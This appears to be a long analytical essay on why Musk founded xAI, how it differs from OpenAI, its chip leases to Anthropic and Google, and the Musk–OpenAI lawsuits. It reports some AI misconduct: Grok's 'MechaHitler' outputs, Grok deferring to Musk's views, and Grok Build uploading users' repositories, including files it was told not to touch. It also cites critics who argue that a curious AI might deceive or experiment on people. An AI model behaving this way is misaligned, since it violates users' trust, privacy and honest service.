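People noticed the contradiction at once. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) said in its headline that the announcement came "just weeks after calling for A.I. development to be stalled." OpenAI later made the more serious accusation, in its counterclaims, that the pause would have held OpenAI back while everyone else, and Musk in particular, caught up.

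Musk answered the charge on the day he launched xAI, in an online discussion with two members of Congress. He said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic," so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way," according to NBC San Diego. A month earlier he had said he never expected anyone to agree to the pause, as Fortune (2023) reported. He was right that a pause was unlikely. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it "sort of a collective action problem," and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead.

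It is not hypocritical to want everyone to stop developing AI but to keep going when they won't. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015. Musk had also been warning about AI for years before he sold a chatbot. In 2017 he tweeted that AI was a vastly greater risk than North Korea.

The problem with Musk's answer is that the pause would not have held xAI back. xAI had no model anywhere near GPT-4, so it could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training smaller systems without breaking the terms. The pause would have ended around late September, before xAI released Grok in November. Musk was therefore asking his competitors to accept a delay that he would not face himself, at a time when few people knew he had a company. On the other hand, he expected everyone to ignore the letter, which made it a poor way to slow OpenAI down. It seems most likely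 that he believed in the pause and saw no reason to let it delay his own plans.

In an account written for a lawsuit, OpenAI also alleges that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential records, claiming to be concerned that Microsoft was taking advantage of OpenAI, and never disclosed that Musk was building a competitor. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the records, the lawyer allegedly said OpenAI would "regret this conversation." Worrying about showing internal records to a competitor is reasonable, but OpenAI almost certainly knew that Musk had become one.

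### What Musk told Isaacson

The most detailed account of the decision from before the lawsuit comes from Walter Isaacson, who was following Musk for a biography in early 2023. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Isaacson writes that Musk "summoned" Altman to Twitter's offices that February and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Musk challenged him to explain how a nonprofit built on donations could legally become a business that could make millions. Altman tried to show that this was legitimate, said he owned no shares himself, and offered some to Musk, who refused.

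In March Musk asked Isaacson to come to Austin to talk. They sat by the pool at Zilis's house and left their phones indoors because Musk was afraid someone could listen in. He asked what could be done to make AI safe. He said that computer intelligence was growing exponentially, while human intelligence was leveling off because people were having too few children. "I can't just sit around and do nothing," he said. He wondered whether Twitter was worth so much of his time, and said he did not need to be richer. He said he had to launch Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, and also focus on making AI safe, and told Isaacson, "That's why I'm starting an AI company."

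Isaacson believed him but saw other motives too. He wrote that Musk had a "compulsion to ride to the rescue" and was "resentful" that he had started and funded OpenAI but ended up on the sidelines. This was Isaacson's interpretation after spending a lot of time with Musk, not something Musk said about himself. Isaacson's sympathetic scenes also call for some caution, because Musk knew he was talking to his biographer and later agreed to let him use the conversation.

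If OpenAI's success provoked Musk to start xAI, it was the success of ChatGPT, not GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days after Musk incorporated xAI and at least two weeks after he had begun recruiting. Isaacson nevertheless describes the releases of GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard before introducing Musk's wish to intervene, and OpenAI, in its counterclaims, lists GPT-4's success among the things Musk could not tolerate.

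Altman is one of the best witnesses to Musk's sincerity. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk," but added, "I think he does really care," and said Musk was very stressed about humanity's future. Isaacson quoted these remarks five months before the first lawsuit. By 2025 OpenAI's lawyers were writing that Musk had been "feigning concern" and wanted the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk." Altman's earlier judgment is more persuasive because Musk had been attacking him for months and Altman had little to gain by being generous.

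In April Musk gave Babuschkin's team the goals of making a bot that could write code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT models, and eventually a form of AGI that would reason and pursue the truth. OpenAI already had the first two kinds of product. On 14 July, two days after launching xAI, Musk said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023). The launch team was 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked for Google or DeepMind. The company's website named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser (Fortune, 2023).

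### Ranking the motives

Musk's main motive for founding xAI was opposition to OpenAI, and he did it in 2023 mostly because ChatGPT had created an opening. He also feared Google, but that fear mattered less on its own. His data and engineers were more the means of starting xAI than a reason for it.

The investor Mark Cuban suggested in May 2023 that Musk was starting a chatbot company because he could train a model on "the entire Twitter firehose" and take on Google, Meta and OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson put the total at more than a trillion tweets, with 500 million added each day. But Musk told Isaacson that he had recognized the value of this data only after buying Twitter. His first idea, in January 2023, was to charge other companies for the data and make it harder for Google and Microsoft to use.

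Tesla's data and engineers explain even less of Musk's decision to start xAI. Tesla's cars sent back 160 billion frames of video a day, and Musk boasted that if Tesla and OpenAI had to swap tasks, Tesla would win. This probably made him more confident that he could catch up. But driving footage does little to help build a chatbot or a coding tool, and if Tesla's engineers had been the main reason, he could have built the lab inside Tesla, as he had planned to do in 2018.

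Musk's fear of Google was older than xAI. He had argued with Page about AI since at least 2013, and in December 2018 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," in an email listed by Tech Emails. He was still criticizing Page to Carlson in 2023. But a ten-year-old worry can't explain why he acted that winter. It also gave him a reason to be pleased with OpenAI, which had become a far stronger competitor to Google than he had predicted. It became a reason to start a new company only once he had decided that OpenAI was a tool of Microsoft.

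ChatGPT fits the timing much better. Musk had been angry in October 2022, but the earliest reports of his recruiting come from February 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many people would use a chatbot. Money was probably not the main attraction, because he had repeatedly turned down OpenAI shares that would have been worth a fortune. Influence may have mattered more. Isaacson says Musk worried that Microsoft's and Google's chatbots would become politically indoctrinated, and that worry became pressing once millions of people were asking chatbots questions. This motive is hard to separate from the first one, because OpenAI had created the market and Microsoft's $10 billion investment came in the same few months.

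Opposition to OpenAI can be put first among Musk's motives because it appears in nearly everything he said before the lawsuit, in private and in public. He complained about the license in 2020, the valuation in 2022 and the chatbot's politics that winter, and he questioned Altman in person while recruiting a rival team. Opposition also explains why he wanted a new lab when he could have had a stake in OpenAI.

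It is less clear how much of that opposition was principled. Musk set up xAI as a for-profit company, so he can't have thought that profiting from AI was wrong in itself. He could answer that he objected to turning a charity into a business, and that he was free to start a business with his own money. That position is consistent, but in 2017 he had supported a for-profit OpenAI that he wanted to run. The shares he refused would have made him a minority investor in a company that Altman led, whereas xAI gave him the control that his OpenAI co-founders had denied him. He may well have believed that AI would be safer in his hands, in which case his concern about safety and his wish for control both led him to start xAI.

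## How has xAI set itself apart from OpenAI and other labs?

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that AGI was coming anyway and that he could either watch or take part. He wanted to offer something "hopefully better than Google Deep Mind or OpenAI Microsoft," according to Hawley in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*. He warned against training AI to be politically correct and called OpenAI "super closed source" and "voracious for profit," and xAI was supposed to be better on all three counts.

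### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Musk argued that making an AI lie is dangerous. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which, as he reads the film, turns murderous when people tell it to lie. He thought it was similarly dangerous to train a chatbot not to say what it thinks is true.

Musk said xAI would build an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" rather than give it a fixed morality. If you program a morality into an AI, he said, someone can invert it and get the opposite. He called this the "Waluigi problem," after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. He expected a curious, truth-seeking superintelligence to keep people around because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity."

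This argument conflates honesty with curiosity. An honest AI tells people what it believes, which would help anyone checking whether it is safe. A curious AI wants to learn, and might deceive people if that helped it learn more. Musk's case for honesty is fairly strong, and most objections are to curiosity.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that he felt "deep affection" for xAI's plan. He agreed that there was something creepy about programming one person's or culture's morality into an AI, and he allowed that the plan might only be a first draft. But he thought it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did, pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies."

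*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a darker version of the same objection, in which the AI is curious about the effects of different methods of torture. The post also argues that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instill as human values. If so, the plan doesn't make AI safety any easier, and it gives the AI a worse goal.

An AI's interest in people would protect their freedom only if it found them more interesting free than captive. A defender of Musk could reply that people are most interesting when free, since a living civilization has more to teach than a captive one. That may be true, but the AI might still learn faster from experiments, or decide one day that it had learned enough about us.

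The Waluigi problem also counts against Musk's own plan to train a truthful AI. If training an AI to be good makes it easy to turn bad, then training it to be truthful should make it easy to turn dishonest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticized the plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that the plan has already misfired because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Their example is from July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk complained afterwards that the problem lay deeper than those instructions, in the underlying model. The incident is good evidence that xAI could not reliably get the behavior it wanted, but weaker evidence of what a truly curious AI would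 do, since nobody has built one.

Grok has also failed at truth-seeking in a more ordinary way. In the same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions, such as ones about the conflict in the Middle East, even when they hadn't asked for his views. That November, it ranked him as "the world's top human." Musk had also announced changes to Grok in July to correct answers he considered too liberal, and he may have been right about some of them. These incidents don't prove that Grok is less accurate than ChatGPT overall. But both companies need someone to decide which answers count as true, and at xAI that person often seems to be Musk.

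In 2023 Musk described truth-seeking as a way to keep a superintelligence from destroying us, but by 2026 SpaceX was using it as a reason to buy Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus for its stock offering, defines truth-seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality." SpaceX tells investors there that this "drives superior model outputs and higher utility intelligence."

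### Open models, a generation late

When Musk first sued OpenAI in late February 2024, he complained that it had closed its models, which was awkward because xAI had not opened its own. On 11 March he promised to make Grok open source within a week, and on 17 March xAI released the architecture and weights of Grok-1. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Less than two weeks later, xAI announced Grok-1.5, which would replace the model it had just given away.

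| Model | First announced | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024, under the Apache license, which allows commercial use |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | None |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025, as Grok 2.5, under a license that restricts commercial use |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.7 | July 2025 to September 2026 | None |

xAI released the weights of Grok-2 only after it had put out two newer generations of Grok. It has not released the weights of its best model since Grok-1.

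xAI has been open in some smaller ways. It publishes system prompts for Grok, which are the standing instructions the chatbot receives before a user's message. In July 2026 it also released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, though under pressure. Two days earlier a researcher had reported that the tool was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI, including files they had told it not to touch.

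In early 2024, releasing model weights set xAI apart from OpenAI, which had not released the weights of a major language model for years. The difference is much smaller now, because both companies release the weights of some models but not their strongest ones. In August 2025, xAI released Grok-2's weights, and OpenAI released two open-weight models under the Apache license, which is more permissive than Grok-2's.

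There are decent reasons for a lab to keep its best models closed, including safety. Musk agreed in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time. But he can't fault OpenAI for this when xAI does the same.

### From public benefit to public company

xAI began with a legal commitment to do good. As a Nevada public benefit corporation, it promised a "material positive impact on society and the environment," according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

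By May 2024 xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It did not announce the change, and it had never published an impact report. The change became public in 2025 after an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings. Musk's lawyer seems not to have known about it, because court papers against OpenAI still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025.

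Critics say that Nevada law makes it hard for shareholders to hold a company to such a promise, so xAI probably gave up very little by dropping it. But keeping it would also have restricted xAI very little. The timing was bad for Musk, who had just accused OpenAI of abandoning its duty to the public. OpenAI's business has since become a public benefit corporation, while xAI is now part of an ordinary company.

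At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, got Musk to agree that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies. Musk said he considered them "socially beneficial," according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. Savitt then asked why he had not founded another nonprofit since 2018. Musk answered that he thought he had already founded one, "but they stole it."

This explains why he was bitter, but not why xAI had to be a business. He could have founded a second nonprofit with stronger protections against the same thing happening. His answer from 2017 and 2018 would have been better: donors would never provide the billions a frontier lab needs. But he could hardly tell the jury that, because OpenAI's excuse was the same.

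Musk also testified that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. He said he was worried that a nonprofit had suddenly become a for-profit "with unlimited profit." xAI did not convert from a charity as OpenAI did, but it has never had a profit cap, so the risk from unlimited profit applies to it too.

At the launch, Musk had said xAI would be freer than Google or Microsoft because it was not publicly traded and so did not face the market incentives that "push companies in questionable directions" (Hawley). That advantage ended on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX sold shares to the public in the largest stock offering ever.

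Musk can still resist those incentives. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the offering, enough to choose the whole board. But protection against bad incentives then depends on his own judgment, which his OpenAI co-founders refused to rely on in 2017.

### Renting to rivals

Musk has been as rude about Anthropic as about OpenAI. In September 2025 he wrote that Anthropic never had a chance of winning, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. In February 2026, after Anthropic had raised $30 billion, he accused it of stealing training data and hating Western civilization. Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* reported that he told the company its AI hated "Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men." In March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical. He may also have had a commercial grievance,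 since Anthropic had reportedly cut off xAI's access to its Claude models in January.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built to train Grok. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Euronews (2026). Musk wrote the same day that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and that no one had "set off my evil detector."

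He may have been sincerely impressed, but he also had a large financial reason to be. Grok was not using all the computers that xAI had bought. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Chkaiban expected the lease to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

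The real figure was much higher. Anthropic, which Musk had called evil in February, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after lower payments in May and June, for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbor, Colossus II. That monthly payment is more than the $818 million in revenue that SpaceX's whole AI business, including Grok and X, had in the first three months of 2026.

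Musk said that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contained such a clause. It may not matter much, because either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The original filing of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave them that right from the start, while the June version delays it for three months. Musk therefore has some power over a competitor, but ending the deal would cost him $15 billion a year.

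Google followed in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 to lease about 110,000 chips, a contract worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Next Web. Google already has plenty of computers, so the lease probably doesn't change who wins. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Musk's old fear of Google's dominance.

Musk has also changed how he describes xAI's rivalry with OpenAI. At the launch he welcomed it, saying that competition "makes companies honest." On the witness stand he said xAI was only "technically" a competitor, with a "very small market share." xAI is much smaller, but Musk also had a good reason to play down the rivalry, because OpenAI was arguing that he had sued to help his own company. Weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus listed OpenAI first among the company's main AI competitors, ahead of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

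### xAI's purpose under SpaceX

Now that xAI belongs to SpaceX, the SpaceX prospectus is the best guide to xAI's purpose. SpaceX wrote it to sell shares, so its forecasts deserve some suspicion, but companies can face legal trouble for misstating facts in such documents. The combined company's mission is to make life multiplanetary, "to understand the true nature of the universe," and to spread consciousness to the stars. The second goal is xAI's old mission.

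SpaceX now tells investors that it believes "physical infrastructure, not models," will be the main difference between AI companies. To set its own AI business apart, it cites bringing the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and its plan to start putting data centers in orbit as early as 2028. In 2023, Musk said almost the opposite, that the important thing was the kind of AI people built.

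Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, asked whether xAI was leaving its founding mission behind. Roytburg saw the Anthropic deal as the start of Musk's shift from trying to lead the race to being "the landlord of AI." Analysts told her the timing had a lot to do with the stock offering, because investors value cloud-computing companies more highly than rocket companies.

That goes a bit too far, because xAI is still trying to build leading models. It released three new versions of Grok between July and September 2026 and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when SpaceX filed the prospectus. In August SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX sees a much larger market in AI applications for businesses, which it valued at $22.7 trillion, than in AI infrastructure, which it valued at $2.4 trillion. Both estimates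 are very speculative, but they suggest that the company does not plan to rely on rent for its income.

Opposition to OpenAI therefore explains why Musk founded xAI, but it has not described the company well since February 2026. xAI's largest known customers are two other frontier labs. All eleven researchers who launched it with Musk had left by the end of March. OpenAI is one of several competitors, and Musk does not always use it as his benchmark. When he promoted Grok 4.5 in July, he called it "Opus-class," after Anthropic's Opus models.

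Idle chips and an approaching stock offering are enough to explain the Anthropic lease, and they also explain the deal with Google. The lease could also be seen as a move against OpenAI, since it strengthened OpenAI's closest rival while Musk was fighting OpenAI in court, and he may well have welcomed that.

Some of the hostility remains. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing its experience of Musk's companies "violating contracts." It lifted the restriction on 2 December, so OpenAI now supplies a company that SpaceX owns.

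## What did the lawsuits between Musk and OpenAI settle?

The lawsuits have settled very little about whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk lost the main case in May 2026 because he filed it too late, and no judge or jury has ruled on whether OpenAI did what he accused it of. xAI has also joined or brought suits. It lost one before trial and is still pursuing another.

| Case | Filed | Latest known state |
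|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI, state court | February 2024 | Musk withdrew it in June 2024 |
| Musk against OpenAI and Microsoft, federal court | August 2024 | The judge dismissed it as too late on 18 May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal |
| OpenAI's countersuit against Musk | April 2025 | The judge let it go ahead in August 2025 |
| xAI and X against Apple and OpenAI | August 2025 | Apple settled in September 2026, and the case against OpenAI continues |
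| xAI against OpenAI over trade secrets | September 2025 | The judge dismissed it on 15 June 2026, and xAI is appealing |

### Two suits over one grievance

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to remain an open nonprofit. His claim was weak because he had no signed contract, only emails and OpenAI's founding documents. He withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on his claim.

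On 5 August Musk sued again, this time in federal court, with a longer list of claims, including fraud and racketeering. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant, and Zilis and xAI joined him as plaintiffs. xAI had never donated to OpenAI, but it had a stake in the case because the plaintiffs now also accused OpenAI of pressing investors not to fund its rivals.

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit before the trial. A plaintiff generally has to show that he is likely to win and that, without the injunction, he would suffer harm no court could repair later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the parties in February 2025 that Musk's claim of irreparable harm was a stretch, and in March she refused the injunction. She instead offered an early trial on the central question, so she evidently thought it deserved one.

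The judge then narrowed the case, removing the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty in May 2025. In August she dismissed three more claims with prejudice, so Musk could not bring them again. Two of those were racketeering claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). California's attorney general, whose job includes protecting charitable assets, had declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025.

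Three claims reached the jury. The main one was that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donated money for the purpose the donor intended. The others were that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them commit the breach.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering the injunction, Musk and a group of investors that included xAI offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman refused the same day and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. OpenAI's board formally rejected the bid four days later.

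OpenAI did not want to sell, but the offer still complicated its plan at the time to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have been entitled to a fair price for giving up control, and anyone who thought OpenAI was paying too little could now point to the $97.4 billion offer. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped the conversion.

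Musk's bid was a clever way to keep the charity from selling itself cheaply, if that was all he wanted. But he was also suing to stop a for-profit company from taking over the charity's assets, and the bid would have handed them to a group that included his own for-profit company. The nonprofit did well to refuse. By the time of the trial, OpenAI's lawyers were saying that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

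OpenAI countersued in April 2025. It called the offer a "sham bid" and described it as part of a campaign that also included press attacks, posts to Musk's more than 200 million followers and "harassing legal claims." OpenAI wrote that Musk had "tried every tool available" to harm it.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 12 August 2025 that Musk had to face these claims, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. This was a limited win for OpenAI, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. She did not find that the bid was a sham. The jury in May 2026 did not consider the countersuit, and there seems to be no reported ruling on it since.

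### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial began on 27 April 2026 in Oakland. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into two phases. A jury would consider whether the defendants were liable, and if they were, she alone would decide the remedy. The jury was advisory, so she could have rejected its verdict, although she had said she would very likely follow it, according to Local News Matters.

According to Fortune (2026), Musk demanded $150 billion and the undoing of OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board.

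Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Brockman now had a stake worth $30 billion. Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had not come with conditions specific enough to create a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years ago. They also argued that the nonprofit was now one of the best funded in the world.

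The jury resolved none of this. Its nine members began deliberating on the morning of 18 May, and the judge started the second phase without them. An expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. He had been speaking for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jury had reached a verdict, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

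Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* goes through the verdict form. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both the charitable-trust claim and the unjust-enrichment claim too late. They then skipped every remaining question, as instructed, so they did not decide whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman had done anything wrong.

The jury also didn't decide on OpenAI's two other defenses. One was laches, an unreasonable delay in suing that harms the other side. The other was unclean hands, the argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. A finding on unclean hands would have shown much more about Musk's conduct than a finding on dates.

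Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim that OpenAI had breached a trust.

### When the three years began

A statute of limitations is a deadline for suing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, starting when he knew, or should have known, enough to bring the claim. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if the three years began before 5 August 2021.

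The American Bazaar lists different cut-off dates for the other claims. The date for unjust enrichment was 5 August 2022, because that claim had a limit of only two years. For Microsoft it was 14 November 2021, three years before Musk added the company to his suit.

Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, because the facts were disputed and she thought a jury should hear them.

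On the main claim, the jury found that Musk knew enough to sue before August 2021, though it didn't have to give an exact date and didn't. By then Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit, OpenAI had announced it publicly, and Musk had complained on Twitter about Microsoft's exclusive license. His "bait and switch" texts of October 2022 came more than a year after the cut-off. He would probably have lost even if the cut-off had been counted back from his first lawsuit, since the draft terms, the announcement and the Twitter complaint all came by 2020.

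The jury found only that Musk brought his claims too late, and it did not have to decide why. Both sides have overstated what the verdict means. Savitt, for example, told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," and said the jury had found that Musk was sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

Musk said he had lost "on a calendar technicality" and that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The jury did not find that they had stolen anything. Musk is right that the merits remain undecided, but the finding is more than a technicality, because the nine jurors rejected his testimony that he could not have sued earlier. They either did not believe him or thought he should have realized sooner that he had a claim.

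The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and attacked Gonzalez Rogers as a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf." There is no reported decision in that appeal. Musk will struggle to win it if he only disputes the dates, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. His complaint about the judge is also weak where the deadline is concerned, since she could have accepted OpenAI's argument about it months earlier and spared the company a trial.

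### A trial that left out AI safety

Each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on it or arguing about it at length, and she did not let the lawyers respond when jurors sent questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial."

With the jury out of the room, she said the "entire trial is a gigantic irony" because Musk was alleging that OpenAI's for-profit structure made AI more dangerous while he was building a for-profit AI company "in the exact space."

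This was an aside, not a ruling. It is a fair criticism of Musk's warnings about profit and safety, but not an answer to his legal claim, which was about what OpenAI had done with donated money. Keeping safety out was probably the right way to run a trial about a charitable trust, but it meant that three weeks of testimony did little to establish which company is more careful.

### The suits by Musk's companies

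xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had poached its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. The complaint centered on Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, explains. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but gave xAI until mid-March to try again. xAI came back with further allegations, including that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to discuss the work he had done at his previous employer.

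Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June and did not allow another. She found that it was speculative and at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under federal trade-secret law. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets.

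xAI's defeat was more substantial than Musk's own, because Lin considered OpenAI's alleged conduct. But the case never reached trial, and Lin was judging the complaint rather than testimony or internal documents from OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

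xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed." A judge can award costs under the federal trade-secret law when a company has sued in bad faith, so a ruling for OpenAI might say something about why xAI sued. None seems to have been reported yet. OpenAI's own position was a little uncomfortable, because Apple had sued it over trade secrets four days earlier.

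In the other case, xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. They alleged that the two companies were conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, and that the arrangement strengthened OpenAI while limiting competition from other chatbots.

Musk's companies settled with Apple on 14 September 2026. Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple with prejudice but left those against OpenAI in place (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The terms are secret. OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see them, arguing that they might undermine the claims it still faced (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman ordered the companies to show him the agreement privately, then ruled that it was not relevant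 to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

Without the terms, it is hard to tell who won. Apple may have offered Musk's companies something valuable, or the companies may have dropped a weak claim.

### Musk's motives for suing

OpenAI says Musk is using his lawsuits to compete with it. Savitt told the jury in his opening that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor," according to Time (2026). Musk says he was trying to stop people from looting a charity.

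The best evidence is what people wrote before the lawsuits. In 2015 Altman asked Musk to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, which was "critical," because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. A few weeks later Altman told him that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk therefore cared about how OpenAI would use his money long before he had a rival company. The exchange does not show that he made a nonprofit structure a permanent condition of his gifts, and his 2017 emails are strong evidence that he did not.

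Private notes such as Brockman's are better still, because the writer is not trying to persuade anyone. The emails are authentic but need more care, because each side picked the ones it wanted people to read, and a message from a tense negotiation may be partly a bluff.

Testimony is weaker evidence. Musk, Altman and Brockman all had large amounts of money or their reputations at stake, and they were recalling conversations from up to eleven years earlier. Zilis was close to Musk and was herself a plaintiff. Testimony is most believable when it hurts the witness's own side, as when Musk admitted that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok.

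Most of the evidence for OpenAI's account is about timing. Musk had known about the for-profit since 2019 but didn't sue until a year after he founded xAI and about four months after xAI released Grok. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. The remedies Musk sought would also have helped xAI a great deal, since OpenAI would have lost its chief executive and the structure it used to raise money.

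Altman's brief removal from OpenAI could also explain the timing of Musk's first suit, which came three months later. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman for a lack of candor, and he was back within days. Musk's lawyers argued that this episode, and Microsoft's part in it, showed that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business. It could well have convinced Musk that complaining in private was useless.

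Musk answered the charge of self-interest most directly in early April 2026, about three weeks before the trial, when he asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. Until then he had stood to receive the money himself.

The request is decent evidence that Musk was not suing to get richer, which was never very likely given his fortune, but much weaker evidence that he was not suing to hurt a competitor. A $150 billion judgment would have left OpenAI's business with far less money for chips and researchers, whether Musk or the nonprofit received it. The nonprofit would also have gained less than the full amount, because it owns about a quarter of the business and so would have borne part of the loss. Musk also continued to ask for Altman's removal.

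Still, someone who believed in Musk's legal claim should have wanted the money to go to the charity, and Musk could have asked for that from the start. He was also angry about the for-profit before he founded xAI. It seems most likely that he had a sincere grievance, put up with it for years, and took it to court once he was competing with OpenAI and had more to gain by winning.

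## How much of xAI came from OpenAI?

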